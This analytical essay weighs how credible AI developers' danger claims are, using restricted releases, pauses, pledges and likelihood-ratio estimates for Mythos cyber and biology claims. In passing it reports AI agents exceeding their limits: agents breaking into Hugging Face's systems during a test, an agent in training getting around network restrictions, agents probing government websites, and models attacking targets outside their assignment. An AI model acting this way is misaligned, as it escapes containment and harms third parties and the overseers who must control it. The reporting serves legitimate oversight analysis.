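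Foreign allies could provide a similar check, because they have their own experts and don't answer to American officials. The June order weakened this check. Straight Arrow reports that it barred Britain's AISI from using Mythos, and AISI was one of the few government bodies that had tested the model and published the results.

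## Restrictions and other costly signals

Anthropic gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the open market. Companies seldom do that without a reason, so the restriction looks like stronger evidence that the model is dangerous than the announcement does. How much stronger depends on whether Anthropic would also have restricted a model less dangerous than it claimed.

### When an act separates true claims from false ones

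The economist Michael Spence worked out the general condition in 1973 by studying job markets. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, but a hard degree takes able students less effort. If the higher salary is worth that effort only to able students, employers can rely on the degree as a sign of ability even if the course taught nothing useful. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) explains that the cost has to vary with the quality of what the seller offers, so expense alone is not enough. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) adds that the act must be costly to a dishonest sender but may cost an honest one nothing.

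For a restricted release, let R be the revenue that the developer gives up and B the benefit of being believed. Let H be the harm to the developer that the restriction avoids if the danger is real, such as lawsuits after an attack. A developer with a dangerous model gains B + H by restricting it, and one with a harmless model gains only B. Both lose R. Only the developer with the dangerous model will restrict when:

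B < R < B + H

Suppose R is 100, B is 50 and H is 80. A developer with a dangerous model gains 130 by restricting it, at a cost of 100, so it restricts. A developer whose model isn't dangerous would gain only 50 for the same cost, so it releases the model. Readers can therefore infer danger from a restriction. Now suppose the developer has too few chips to serve many more customers. It loses little by turning some away, so R falls to 40. Both kinds of developer then restrict, and readers can no longer tell from a restriction whether the model is dangerous.

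The condition can also fail in the other direction. If nobody could trace an attack back to the model, H might be only 30. Even the developer with the dangerous model would then release it, because 80 is less than 100, and readers would be wrong to take the release as reassurance.

The result for R = 40 assumes that the audience rewards every restriction in full. Suppose instead that the benefit is 50 times the probability that readers give the claim after seeing the restriction. With R = 40, bluffing is then worthwhile only if that probability is above 80%, so developers with harmless models would restrict just often enough to keep it at 80%. For readers who started at 20%, the restriction would be strong evidence. But if R fell below 10, every bluffer would gain by restricting even if readers stayed at 20%, and the restriction would again be uninformative.

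Readers can reason this precisely only if they know R, and outsiders rarely do. A reader who thinks R is equally likely to be 100 or 40, and the audience rewards restrictions in full, should expect all developers with dangerous models to restrict them, and half of those with harmless models to do the same. The likelihood ratio is then 2, no better than for the invented announcement in the first example, and it raises a reader's probability from 20% to 33%.

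### Four kinds of cost

The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make a threat believable. It can sink costs, by spending money it will not get back, or tie its hands, by arranging to suffer later if it backs down. Quek observes that these differ both in when the sender bears the cost and in whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. Combining the two distinctions gives four kinds of cost.

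| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example from AI | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever happens | A donation to software maintainers | May be small for the donor |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise to pause training | The developer may withdraw the promise |
| Instalment | Later, whatever happens | Sales lost each month that a model stays restricted | The developer may stop paying |
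| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the money by keeping its word | A deposit returned if a claim holds up | Somebody has to judge the claim |

Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. When the United States builds a nuclear base to show that it will defend an ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Quek distinguishes instalments that the sender must keep paying from those it can stop paying. If it can stop, the audience has to guess how long the payments will last.

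A restricted release belongs mostly to the second group. On 7 April, Anthropic had given up almost no sales, and it could have ended the restriction the next day. The restriction became stronger evidence as the weeks passed. Anthropic's promise of up to $100 million in free use for its partners was also an instalment cost, and because the promise said "up to", Anthropic could provide less.

CSET applied the four kinds of cost to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023). Its examples include public commitments to test models (tied hands), testing facilities (sunk costs), long-term verification (instalments) and investment in models whose workings people can understand (reducible costs). The paper warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments. An official may see a delayed product launch as a great sacrifice when a chip shortage would have delayed it anyway.

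In Quek's experiments, sunk, tied-hands and instalment costs improved credibility only when they were high, while reducible costs improved it even when they were low. The experiments didn't test whether people's beliefs were right, but ignoring a small sunk cost seems sensible. For example, Anthropic donated $4 million to open-source organisations when it announced Mythos Preview. That was about 0.0004% of the company's value in June, and a bluffer could easily have afforded it.

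### What the developer believes and what is true

So far the developer has known whether its model is dangerous. In practice it has only a probability, *q*. If restricting brings the benefit B in any case and avoids the harm H only if the danger is real, restricting pays when B + qH exceeds R, which means that:

q > (R − B) / H

With the original figures, the developer restricts the model if it thinks the danger is more than 50/80 = 62.5% likely. If R is 60 instead of 100, the threshold is 12.5%. If R is 40, the developer would restrict the model even if it were sure that the model was harmless. Readers can therefore infer a minimum for the developer's confidence in the danger only when the sacrifice is large.

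This minimum depends on how much the developer cares about other people. If it counts harm to the public as well as harm to itself, so that H is 800, it restricts at any probability above 6.25%. A conscientious developer's restriction is thus weaker evidence of danger than a selfish developer's. OpenAI, for example, said it was unsure whether it was right to hold back GPT-2 when it staged the model's release. A conscientious developer's decision to release a model is more reassuring, since it would have restricted the model at a lower probability.

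A confident developer can also be wrong. Suppose restricting a model is too expensive for any developer that is bluffing, and a developer's tests convince it of the danger for 90% of dangerous models and 15% of harmless ones. The likelihood ratio is 90/15 = 6, so a reader who thought there was a 20% chance that the model was dangerous should raise that to 60% after seeing the restriction. A larger sacrifice would show that the developer was more confident, but it wouldn't make the tests more accurate. Anthropic's employees were presumably sincere when they credited Mythos Preview with major research contributions that later turned out to be smaller.

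Claims of harmlessness are harder to support in this way. Yoder similarly argues that an honest government can often show at little loss to itself that it is willing to fight, but usually has to make itself vulnerable to show that it is friendly. A developer that restricts a dangerous model recovers some of what it gives up, because the restriction avoids H. A developer that delays a harmless model for six months of extra testing to prove that it is harmless loses the sales and avoids no harm.

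### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's "large increase in capabilities". Nine weeks later, on 9 June, it released a safeguarded model of the same class. CNA's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* reports that about 200 organisations had access to Mythos Preview by then.

Anthropic's largest loss was probably in sales, which nobody outside the company can measure. If a public release would have raised its revenue by a tenth, nine weeks without one cost about 1.7% of a year's revenue, or roughly $170 million for every $10 billion of annual revenue. Partners' free use could add up to $100 million at list prices, but it would have cost Anthropic less if those prices included a profit.

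These sums may be small compared with B. CNA put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, when Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public. If the restriction raised that value by 1%, Anthropic's owners gained $9.65 billion. To lose that much in nine weeks, the company would have had to give up sales at a rate of about $56 billion a year. On those figures, R is well below B, so a company that was bluffing would also have imposed the restriction.

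But B includes only what Anthropic gained by restricting the model instead of releasing it. A public model that beat every competitor would also have impressed investors, and CNA suggested that wider access might extend the momentum behind the company's valuation. The extra gain from the restriction could therefore be near zero or negative. We can't tell from the public record whether R exceeded B.

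### Capacity, pricing and publicity

According to the capacity explanation, Anthropic couldn't have served the model to the public in April even if it had wanted to. *Claude Mythos 3 capabilities and additions* argues that the model ran on hardware poorly suited to its size, and that better machines would not be available in sufficient numbers until late 2026. If every chip was already earning money from an older model, Anthropic would have lost only the difference in profit between the two by restricting the new one.

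Later events show that capacity really was short. iTnews's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that the company planned to remove the public version, Claude Fable 5, from ordinary subscriptions two weeks after release and restore it when "sufficient capacity" allowed. In July, the company decided to keep Fable 5 in its more expensive subscriptions after all. The Decoder's *Anthropic slashes Claude Fable 5 limits in Max and Team Premium* reports that it cut general usage limits by a third and let subscribers use only half of the reduced allowance on Fable 5. Willison (2026), in *18th July 2026*, attributes the original plan to worries about capacity and the reversal to competition from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

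But a chip shortage alone does not explain how Anthropic restricted access. A company with too few chips can raise its price until demand falls. Anthropic had already set a price for its partners of $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of its previous model. It could have offered the model to anyone willing to pay that. Instead, it chose customers who maintained important software and gave many of them free use.

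A high price also suggests a commercial motive, since sellers often charge the keenest customers first and cut the price later. Fable 5 cost $10 and $50 per million tokens, 60% less than Mythos Preview. That drop fits the commercial explanation, but it could also have happened because the newer model was cheaper to run. The free use in April is harder to explain as an attempt to make money quickly, although it may have helped Anthropic win long-term customers.

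The June release offers a better test, because Anthropic filtered Fable 5 by subject and kept Mythos 5, the same model with the relevant filters lifted, for trusted partners. Fear of misuse gives a company a reason to block biology and cybersecurity in particular, whereas a shortage of chips does not. In Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, said that the company released Fable 5 when it did because it had become more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had already said in April that it would try out new safeguards on a less dangerous model before offering one like Mythos widely, so it did not invent this explanation afterwards.

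However, a developer seeking publicity might have blocked the same subjects, because doing so disrupted little of its service. iTnews reports Anthropic's estimate that the filters would interrupt fewer than 5% of sessions. In those sessions, the customer usually still got an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8. The June restriction was better aimed at the alleged danger than the April one, but it was also easier for a bluffing developer to copy.

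One of Anthropic's restrictions in June was not evidence of danger. Fable 5 secretly became less useful when it detected somebody trying to build a competing advanced model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic agreed to notify users after developers complained. The company may have had safety reasons for this limit, but hampering competitors would benefit any developer, whether or not its model was dangerous. R was therefore probably negative.

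For a rough estimate of how much the April restriction should move a reader, suppose, as before, that a developer restricts 90% of dangerous models and mistakenly restricts 15% of harmless ones. Suppose also an even chance that capacity or publicity made the restriction worthwhile even for a bluffer. The developer then also restricts half of the remaining 85% of harmless models, for a total of 57.5%. The likelihood ratio is 90/57.5, or about 1.6, which raises a reader from 20% to 28%. If the reader concludes from the June release that the chance of a worthwhile bluff was only 30%, the ratio rises to 2.2 and the reader's probability to 36%. The restriction is evidence of danger, but much weaker evidence than if bluffing had been impossible, in which case the reader would reach 60%.

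Lifting the restriction is not good evidence that the claim of danger was false, either. As competitors release similar models, customers can switch to them, which raises R, and attackers can use them, which lowers H. If R rose from 100 to 140 in the original example, the developer would release the model even if it were dangerous.

The remaining restrictions probably cost Anthropic less than they used to. In September it released Fable 5.1, designed to interrupt harmless requests less often (Business Today, *Anthropic launches Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with lower costs*). On 6 October, it announced three levels of access for security professionals, who could apply to use its best models with fewer filters. Both changes let Anthropic sell more while still blocking most people from the most dangerous functions, so keeping those blocks is weaker evidence than it was in June.

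The government's order in June also took both models off the market, but Anthropic had to comply, so outsiders can't infer anything about the company's beliefs from the lost sales. The government may also have been considering future models. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* argues that if Mythos was not powerful enough to justify such drastic action, a successor soon would be.

### OpenAI's pauses and withheld releases

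OpenAI held back its models several times in the summer and autumn of 2026. These decisions are often evidence of something other than capability.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability. The following month, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused for two weeks part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. By then the break-in was public, and OpenAI had to reassure customers and officials even if its next model was no more dangerous. The pause therefore adds little evidence beyond the incident itself. METR's investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, which is much better evidence than the pause of what the agents could do.

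OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra were more directly about capability. In September, after concluding that the model had reached its Critical level, the company reserved the full cyber functions for a small group of testers and began selling the model without them. It gave up some security customers but could still sell to everyone else, and the word "Critical" may have helped advertise the product. A company with a slightly less capable model could have afforded to do the same.

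A test by AISI provides stronger support. The Next Web reported that, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, an early version of Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures depend on both hacking ability and a tendency to exceed instructions, so an equally capable model that stayed within its assignment would have scored zero.

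In late September, OpenAI announced a much broader pause, covering most work in which its most capable models used tools. News agencies gave different accounts of the cause. The Press Trust of India described an incident on 20 September in which an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. On either account, OpenAI was responding to a failure to contain its agents. The pause had no fixed end and interrupted the company's main work, so it is good evidence that OpenAI thought its controls were inadequate. It is weaker evidence that the models had become more capable, because a company can lose control of a model that is no more capable than the previous one.

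OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the model was poorly aligned. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Giving up a product is expensive, but customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI may have lost fewer sales than it seems. The story came out through a newspaper, which is a reason to think OpenAI did not act for publicity, unless it briefed the reporters itself. None of this shows that GPT-6.1 Astra was better at hacking than the model OpenAI had already released.

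### A pledge that Anthropic could withdraw

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models, once contained a seemingly binding pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

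A company keeps a promise only while breaking it would do the company more harm than keeping it. Suppose that breaking the pledge would do Anthropic 60 units of harm through lost trust, and that a pause would do 40. Anthropic would then keep its word, but if competitors caught up and a pause would do 100 units of harm, it would not. The company can also withdraw the pledge before it has to pause, which probably looks better than breaking it. Suppose that withdrawal does only 20 units of harm, and that there is a 40% chance that the company will soon face a pause that would do 100. In that case it would break its word and suffer 60 units of harm, so leaving the pledge in place does 24 on average (40% of 60). The company does better to withdraw the pledge, although it will probably never face such a pause.

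*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two ways such commitments can fail. The gains from breaking a promise can grow until they exceed a penalty that seemed large when the sender made the promise. The people in charge can also change, or change their minds. The paper discusses how the United States could assure other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, but both problems also apply to companies. A pledge from a small company with a modest market is therefore a poor guide to what the company will do when a pause could cost it billions.

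The new policy is also harder to hold the company to. According to hugobowne's summary in *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, the policy puts less weight on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Outsiders can spot an ignored threshold more easily than a lenient assessment.

Anthropic was not required to restrict Mythos Preview. *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* includes a comment quoting the company's statement that the policy's requirements did not prompt the decision. The commenter contrasts two readings, that the policy had failed to stop a dangerous release and that Anthropic had found a specific danger the policy did not address. Either way, the restriction reflected the company's judgment at the time, so it is better evidence of what Anthropic believed than compliance with a rule would be. But because the policy did not require the restriction,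 it also did not prevent Anthropic from lifting it.

Voluntary access for evaluators is just as easy to withdraw. AISI had tested Mythos Preview, but Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, which cites the *Financial Times*. Anthropic's earlier openness had not committed it to further access, even if some readers took it as a promise. Neither side said their cooperation had ended.

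A revocable pledge still has some value because it shows what the company intended when it made the pledge, and a public withdrawal shows that its plans have changed. A notice period would make the pledge more valuable. If Anthropic had been required to give twelve months' notice before dropping the pause pledge, the pledge would have covered Mythos Preview.

### Acts that would be stronger evidence

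A developer could make its claim more believable by depositing money with a neutral body and forfeiting it if an independent panel rejects the claim. Suppose the panel rejects 60% of false claims and 5% of true ones. A deposit of 100 would then cost a developer 60 on average if its claim is false and 5 if it is true. If being believed is worth 50, only a developer with a true claim will make the deposit.

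A deposit could also help when a restriction has become too cheap to deter bluffing. When scarce capacity cut R to 40, a bluffer could restrict and still come out ahead by 10. Adding a deposit of 20 raises the bluffer's average cost to 52, more than the 50 it gains. An honest developer pays 41 on average and still gains 130. The deposit is a reducible cost, and in Quek's experiments even low reducible costs improved credibility.

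Unlike a restriction, a deposit penalizes a developer for a false claim even if the developer was careless rather than dishonest. The developer therefore has a reason to test the model properly before making the claim.

The claim has to be one that a panel can judge. A panel could decide whether outside reviewers had upheld at least 80% of a model's critical ratings by a certain date, but it could not easily decide whether a model surpasses all but the most skilled humans. Anthropic would have lost a deposit on the 80% claim, since its reviewers agreed with only 56% of the critical ratings. The penalty should depend on a test of the capability, not on whether an attack occurs, because otherwise an honest developer would lose its deposit if its precautions prevented an attack.

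Refunds would work similarly. Quek notes that Spence also described contracts whose terms depend on what buyers later learn about a product's quality. Anthropic could have promised to refund partners if Mythos Preview found no more confirmed serious flaws than Anthropic's previous model did on the same budget. To settle the refunds, someone would have had to compare the two models at equal cost, and no such comparison is public yet.

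The deposit may have to be very large for claims that move a company's share price. If a false claim added $9.65 billion to Anthropic's value and carried a 60% chance of losing the deposit, the deposit would have to exceed about $16 billion to deter the claim, assuming the company kept the gain even when the panel caught it. If exposure wiped out the gain, about $6.4 billion would be enough. A better chance of detection would lower both figures.

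Employees could help expose false claims. In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, Brundage proposes rewards for people anywhere in the world who report false claims that AI is harmless, such as when a company deceives auditors about which model they are testing. He models the rewards on the bounties that American regulators pay for reports of financial fraud. The same rewards could cover exaggerated claims of danger. If they raised the chance of catching a false claim from 60% to 90%, the smallest deposit needed to deter a bluffer in the first example would fall from about 83 to 56. Brundage warns that a badly designed scheme could spread dangerous technology, encourage people to invent misconduct, or put whistleblowers at risk.

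Companies may not volunteer for any of this. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, points out that expensive signals may be incompatible with competitive success, so an honest developer that pays for them could lose customers to one that doesn't. A legal requirement would remove that disadvantage. Agreeing to a deposit would no longer show anything, since every developer would have to make one, but developers would still choose which claims to stake it on.

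## Weighing the grounds together in a cyber claim and a biology claim

By the summer of 2026, anyone who wanted to believe Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview could cite the announcement, the restricted release, praise from partners, remarks by government officials and several outside tests. Some of these reasons may rest on the same tests inside Anthropic, and a reader who counts those separately will become too confident.

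### One test behind several reasons

Suppose, as in the earlier example of a restriction, that a positive result on a developer's internal test has a likelihood ratio of 6. The test comes back positive, and the developer restricts the model, an official it has briefed issues a warning, and a partner that has read its report endorses the model. If none of this would have happened without the positive result, and neither the official nor the partner checked anything, a reader can infer from the three events only that the test was positive. Together they have a ratio of 6, which raises the reader's probability that the claim is true from 20% to 60%. A reader who gave each event its own ratio of 6 would multiply them to get 216 and reach 98%.

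This mistake is easier to make than trusting a hundred reports from Curveball, because a restriction, a warning and an endorsement look different and come from different people. If the developer later publishes the positive result, readers who already counted the restriction should not raise their estimate again.

Supporters often do some checking, but outsiders can't tell how much. Wiblin, a podcast host, observes in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* that the companies and governments with more information seemed to act as if Anthropic's claims were correct. He could not say whether they had confirmed the claims, had signed nondisclosure agreements or wanted to keep good relations with Anthropic.

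### A procedure for combining evidence

A reader can limit double-counting by working through the evidence in a fixed order.

1. State the exact claim, including the version of the model, the comparison and the conditions.
2. Trace each piece of support back to the people who observed something.
3. Give each piece a range of likelihood ratios for that exact claim.
4. Merge pieces that share a source. If nobody knows how much they share, use the strongest piece alone for the low end of the group's range and the product of all the pieces for the high end.
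5. Multiply the prior odds by the ratios of the separate groups, and report the resulting range.

People often go wrong at the start by treating evidence of one ability as evidence of another. In April, Wiblin described Mythos as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth", which he later regretted. He had reasoned that the model could apparently find serious flaws in every major browser and operating system, as the best state hacking groups can, and that those groups can break into almost any ordinary device. But an attacker may need to combine several flaws to break in, and Anthropic had not published enough to show that its model could do this against fully updated systems.

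The rule for merging pieces of evidence is only a convention. It will overstate their combined weight if the pieces share everything, and it can understate it if they share nothing. The rule is mainly useful for making readers write down how they think the pieces are connected.

### Was Mythos Preview a leap in exploit development?

Anthropic wrote of a "striking leap" in Mythos Preview's benchmark scores, but "leap" needs a definition before anyone can assign numbers to it. The claim considered here is that the version given to partners was at least three months ahead of the trend in earlier models at turning software flaws into working exploits.

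Whether there was a leap depends heavily on the choice of three months as the threshold. Taken at face value, Epoch AI's estimate of a seven-month lead implies about a 95% chance that the lead was at least three months, roughly a two-thirds chance that it was at least six, and less than a 10% chance that it was a full year. Two people who agree on all the evidence can therefore disagree about whether there was a leap because they set different thresholds. The answer also depends on which version of the model is judged, since the early checkpoint was only about as good as GPT-5.5.

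All the ratios below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement, Firefox test, April restriction | Anthropic's internal tests | 1.5 to 4 |
| AISI's tests, later exploit benchmarks, Epoch AI's index | Outside tests that overlap | 4 to 12 |
| Partners' praise, officials' remarks, the NSA's reported use | Private experience mixed with Anthropic's briefings | 1.2 to 3 |
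| Small-model experiments | AISLE's tests on flaws that Anthropic had publicised | 0.7 to 1 |
| Patched flaws | Software maintainers | About 1 |
| Everything together | | 5 to 144 |

For example, suppose Anthropic's announcement and its Firefox figures together have a ratio of 1.5 to 2.5, and the restriction has a ratio of 1.3 to 1.6. The merged group then has a ratio of 1.5 to 4. The low end comes from the announcement alone, and the high end is 2.5 × 1.6.

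The outside tests get the highest ratio because AISI wrote its own tasks and would probably have noticed if the model were ordinary. They form one group because Epoch's index includes AISI's results. Patched flaws get a ratio of about 1 because they bear on a different claim. By Wiblin's account, Firefox's security fixes rose from about 25 a month in 2025 to about 65 in February and March, with new tooling and Opus 4.6, and then to 423 in April. This is good evidence that AI had become useful for finding flaws, but a fix doesn't show whether the model could have exploited the flaw.

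A reader who started at 20% should end between 56% and 97%. The true range is probably narrower, because 56% assumes that every group is at its weakest. The geometric midpoint of the combined ratio's range is about 27, which gives 87%.

| Change to the assumptions | Probability that there was a leap |
|---|---|
| None | 56% to 97% |
| Start at 10% instead of 20% | 36% to 94% |
| Start at 40% | 77% to 99% |
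| Leave out the outside tests | 24% to 75% |
| Lower the ratio for the outside tests to between 2 and 4 | 39% to 92% |
| Count AISI and Epoch AI as unrelated, at 4 to 12 each | 83% to 99.8% |

The outside tests provide most of the support for the claim. Without them, the announcement, the restriction, the partners and the officials might barely change a reader's confidence in it. But treating the evidence from AISI and Epoch as unrelated makes a fairly strong case look nearly certain.

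### What Anthropic said about Mythos 5 and biology

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" in developing chemical and biological weapons. It also judged that the model did not cross CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true. A model crosses CB-2 if it can replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. A model that can't replace them could still speed up a team that already has them.

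The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic changed the threshold from whether a model could "significantly help" to whether it could "functionally substitute" for experts. A model that gives significant uplift might well have crossed the older threshold. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi considers replacing experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one.

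The uplift claim is about the model without safeguards, a version most customers can't use. But Anthropic thought a determined, sophisticated state could have a significant chance of getting it, for instance by stealing its weights.

#### The evidence in the system card

Anthropic's strongest evidence of CB-2 ability came from an exercise with a harmless purpose, in which six teams had 16 hours to design a defence for a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using AI, and all six had Mythos 5. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, which suggests that the model made up for the generalists' lack of specialist knowledge.

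Six teams are very few, though. If specialist knowledge no longer mattered, generalists would take the top two places by luck 20% of the time. If a specialist team still beat a generalist team 75% of the time, the chance of that result would be about 4.5% under a standard model of rankings. The likelihood ratio is about 4.4, enough to raise a reader's confidence that specialist knowledge no longer matters from 20% to 52%. One unusually skilled AI user on a generalist team could also have changed the order.

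The graders estimated that the teams would have needed 40 to 95 working days without AI, with an average of 72.5. If a working day is eight hours, that is a speedup of about 36 times. But no team worked without AI, so the speedup depends on the graders' estimate. Experts' estimates of this kind were badly wrong about the 2025 novice trial.

Anthropic did include a comparison group in a chemistry trial, where seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. It reports that the model gave "significant uplift" but not how the ten people scored. If all seven had outscored all three, the trial would be quite informative, because luck alone would produce that result only once in 120 trials. If the two groups' scores had overlapped heavily, it would show very little.

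The most trustworthy automated test may be one from Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. In it, a model has to predict how unfamiliar genetic sequences will perform and design better ones. The data are unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Dyno also had scores from 57 skilled people for comparison, and Mythos 5 did better than 90% of them at prediction. Anthropic calls this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing a new biological agent.

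The evidence against CB-2 came mainly from people's experience with the model. Expert testers found that it recombined published knowledge well but rarely produced ideas they considered new. It also carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. In a trial with five teams planning a catastrophic attack, every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory, so it doesn't know whether they would have worked.

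#### What Anthropic withheld and who saw more

Anthropic did not publish the model's answers, the teams' plans or most of the individual scores. It also did not give the number of expert testers on each panel or say how much the graders disagreed. It had good reason to withhold the plans, but it could have published the panel sizes without helping anyone make a weapon. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), about an earlier set of protections, says the internal version had more detail on company secrets, preliminary analyses and information that could help attackers. A reader who finds a gap can't tell whether the missing detail was left out because it was secret, preliminary or useful to attackers.

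Some outsiders saw more of the evidence. A panel from the consulting firm Deloitte tested the model and found it better than Mythos Preview. Dyno graded the answers to its sequence-design test, outside scientists graded the trials, and SecureBio helped write some of the automated tests. Each saw only part of the evidence, and Anthropic names no outside body that reviewed all of it before the company made its judgment about CB-2. In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering the same kinds of danger. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern it, could have requested an outside review, but according to thezvi it had not.

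There is some reason to expect that such a review would find problems. METR (2026) had access to unpublished material when it reviewed Anthropic's February argument about a different danger, automated research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the company relied on a survey with a small sample and questions that were too coarse. A poorly supported conclusion can still be true, but readers shouldn't assume that the hidden evidence is stronger than what they can see.

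### Putting numbers on the biology claims

The numbers in this table are again illustrative. They are for the claim that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help a well-resourced group make a chemical or biological weapon.

| Evidence | Where it comes from | Illustrative likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's statement, its trials and expert testing, the biology filters on Fable 5 | One programme that Anthropic designed | 2 to 6 |
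| Sequence prediction and design | Dyno's unpublished data | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Earlier outside warnings | Researchers' work with older models | 1 to 1.3 |
| The novice trial | Inexperienced people using models from 2025 | 0.8 to 1 |
| Misuse cases published in September | Anthropic's monitoring of weaker models | About 1 |
| Everything together | | 1.8 to 12 |

The filters should be grouped with Anthropic's trials as evidence because the company added them in response to the trials' results. They are also weaker evidence that Anthropic was alarmed than they seem. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's older biology filters did not run on contractors' traffic for eleven months, during which about 50,000 people had access. That lapse ended before Anthropic released Mythos 5, but it shows that a company can announce a restriction without applying it everywhere.

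One of the outside warnings, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), argued that the models of that time could already guide motivated users toward a biological weapon. If that was right, a stronger model presumably could too. But the paper was about older models, and whether those models really helped people was in dispute.

A reader who starts at 20% ends between 31% and 75% for the biology claim, compared with 56% to 97% for the cyber claim. Many people would start higher, because it is not very surprising that a capable research tool helps researchers with bad intentions. A reader who starts at 50% ends between 64% and 92%.

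The answer depends mostly on how much weight Anthropic's own programme deserves. If its ratio were only 1.2 to 2, perhaps because the company chose the participants and the tasks, a reader who started at 20% would end up between 21% and 49%. If a qualified independent body saw the full evidence and agreed with Anthropic, and its agreement had a ratio of 4 to 10, the original range of 31% to 75% would rise to between 64% and 97%, which is about as strong as the case for the cyber claim.

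The finding that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 is even less informative. It could raise or lower a careful reader's estimate of the chance that the model did cross, depending on how well Anthropic judges close cases. Suppose Anthropic would report a near miss for 50% of models that cross the threshold and for 30% of models that don't, since many of those are so weak that it would report a clear no instead. The ratio in favour of crossing is then 50/30, or about 1.7, and a reader who gave crossing a 20% chance should raise it to 29%. If Anthropic would report a near miss for only 20% of models that cross, the ratio is 20/30 and the reader should lower the chance to 14%.

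Anthropic did not rely on the finding when it released the model. It blocked advanced biology in Fable 5 anyway. thezvi expects this of AI companies in general and says he takes their thresholds seriously but not literally. He would still prefer that they follow the rules literally, because a commitment is supposed to bind a company even when it later thinks the case shouldn't count.

### Why the biology claim is harder to settle

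In cybersecurity, maintainers test the claim every week by accepting or rejecting reports, and by November Anthropic could point to hundreds of patched flaws. Biology has no such stream of results. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases of biological misuse, but none of them involved a model like Mythos 5. The company had to judge the users' intent, and legitimate vaccine research can look much like work on a weapon. Anthropic did not name the researchers or institutions, as The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes, so outsiders cannot follow up.

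The absence of misuse with Mythos 5 is also uninformative, because the filters may have prevented it.

Qualified testers are scarce too for the biology claim. Thousands of people can judge whether an exploit works, often by running it, but Anthropic's crop exercise involved only two world-leading specialists. A company could recruit more people with PhDs, but CB-2 concerns the few experts whom those people can't replace. An evaluator repeating the exercise might have to recruit the same specialists.

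A workable plan for a biological weapon also stays dangerous, whereas publishing an exploit does little harm once users have installed the patch. Anthropic could therefore promise to open its sealed documents within months. A company could publish a hash of a weapon plan, but the document might never be safe to open, in which case the hash would never become evidence.

Proving that a model can help people make a novel weapon would require someone to make one with its help, which nobody should do. An attack could also prove it, but too late for the proof to be useful. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, such as harmless design tasks and expert opinions of written plans, but each leaves some doubt about whether the model could help make a real weapon.

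### Acting on evidence that the public cannot see

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that secret judgments are a poor foundation for safety rules. She took part in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and her subject is the risk that people lose control of AI. She wants the whole industry to follow shared technical standards, and thinks the first step is agreeing on how large the risk is and which protections work. Most companies' claims are too vague to verify or refute, so she wants outside investigators to produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Readers would still have to trust the investigators to be honest, but they wouldn't have to trust their scientific judgment.

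She expects publication to have three benefits. Companies could copy each other's methods. They now learn about these mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry join the debate, who would suffer from a disaster but profit little from speed. Finally, it would show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies that give them access.

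The CB-2 finding illustrates her complaint. One officer at Anthropic reads the internal evidence and makes the final decision. Another developer couldn't apply the same standard to its own model, because it doesn't know how much weight the officer gave to the generalists' success or how many new ideas would have changed the answer. A regulator that wrote "functionally substitute" into law would have the same problem.

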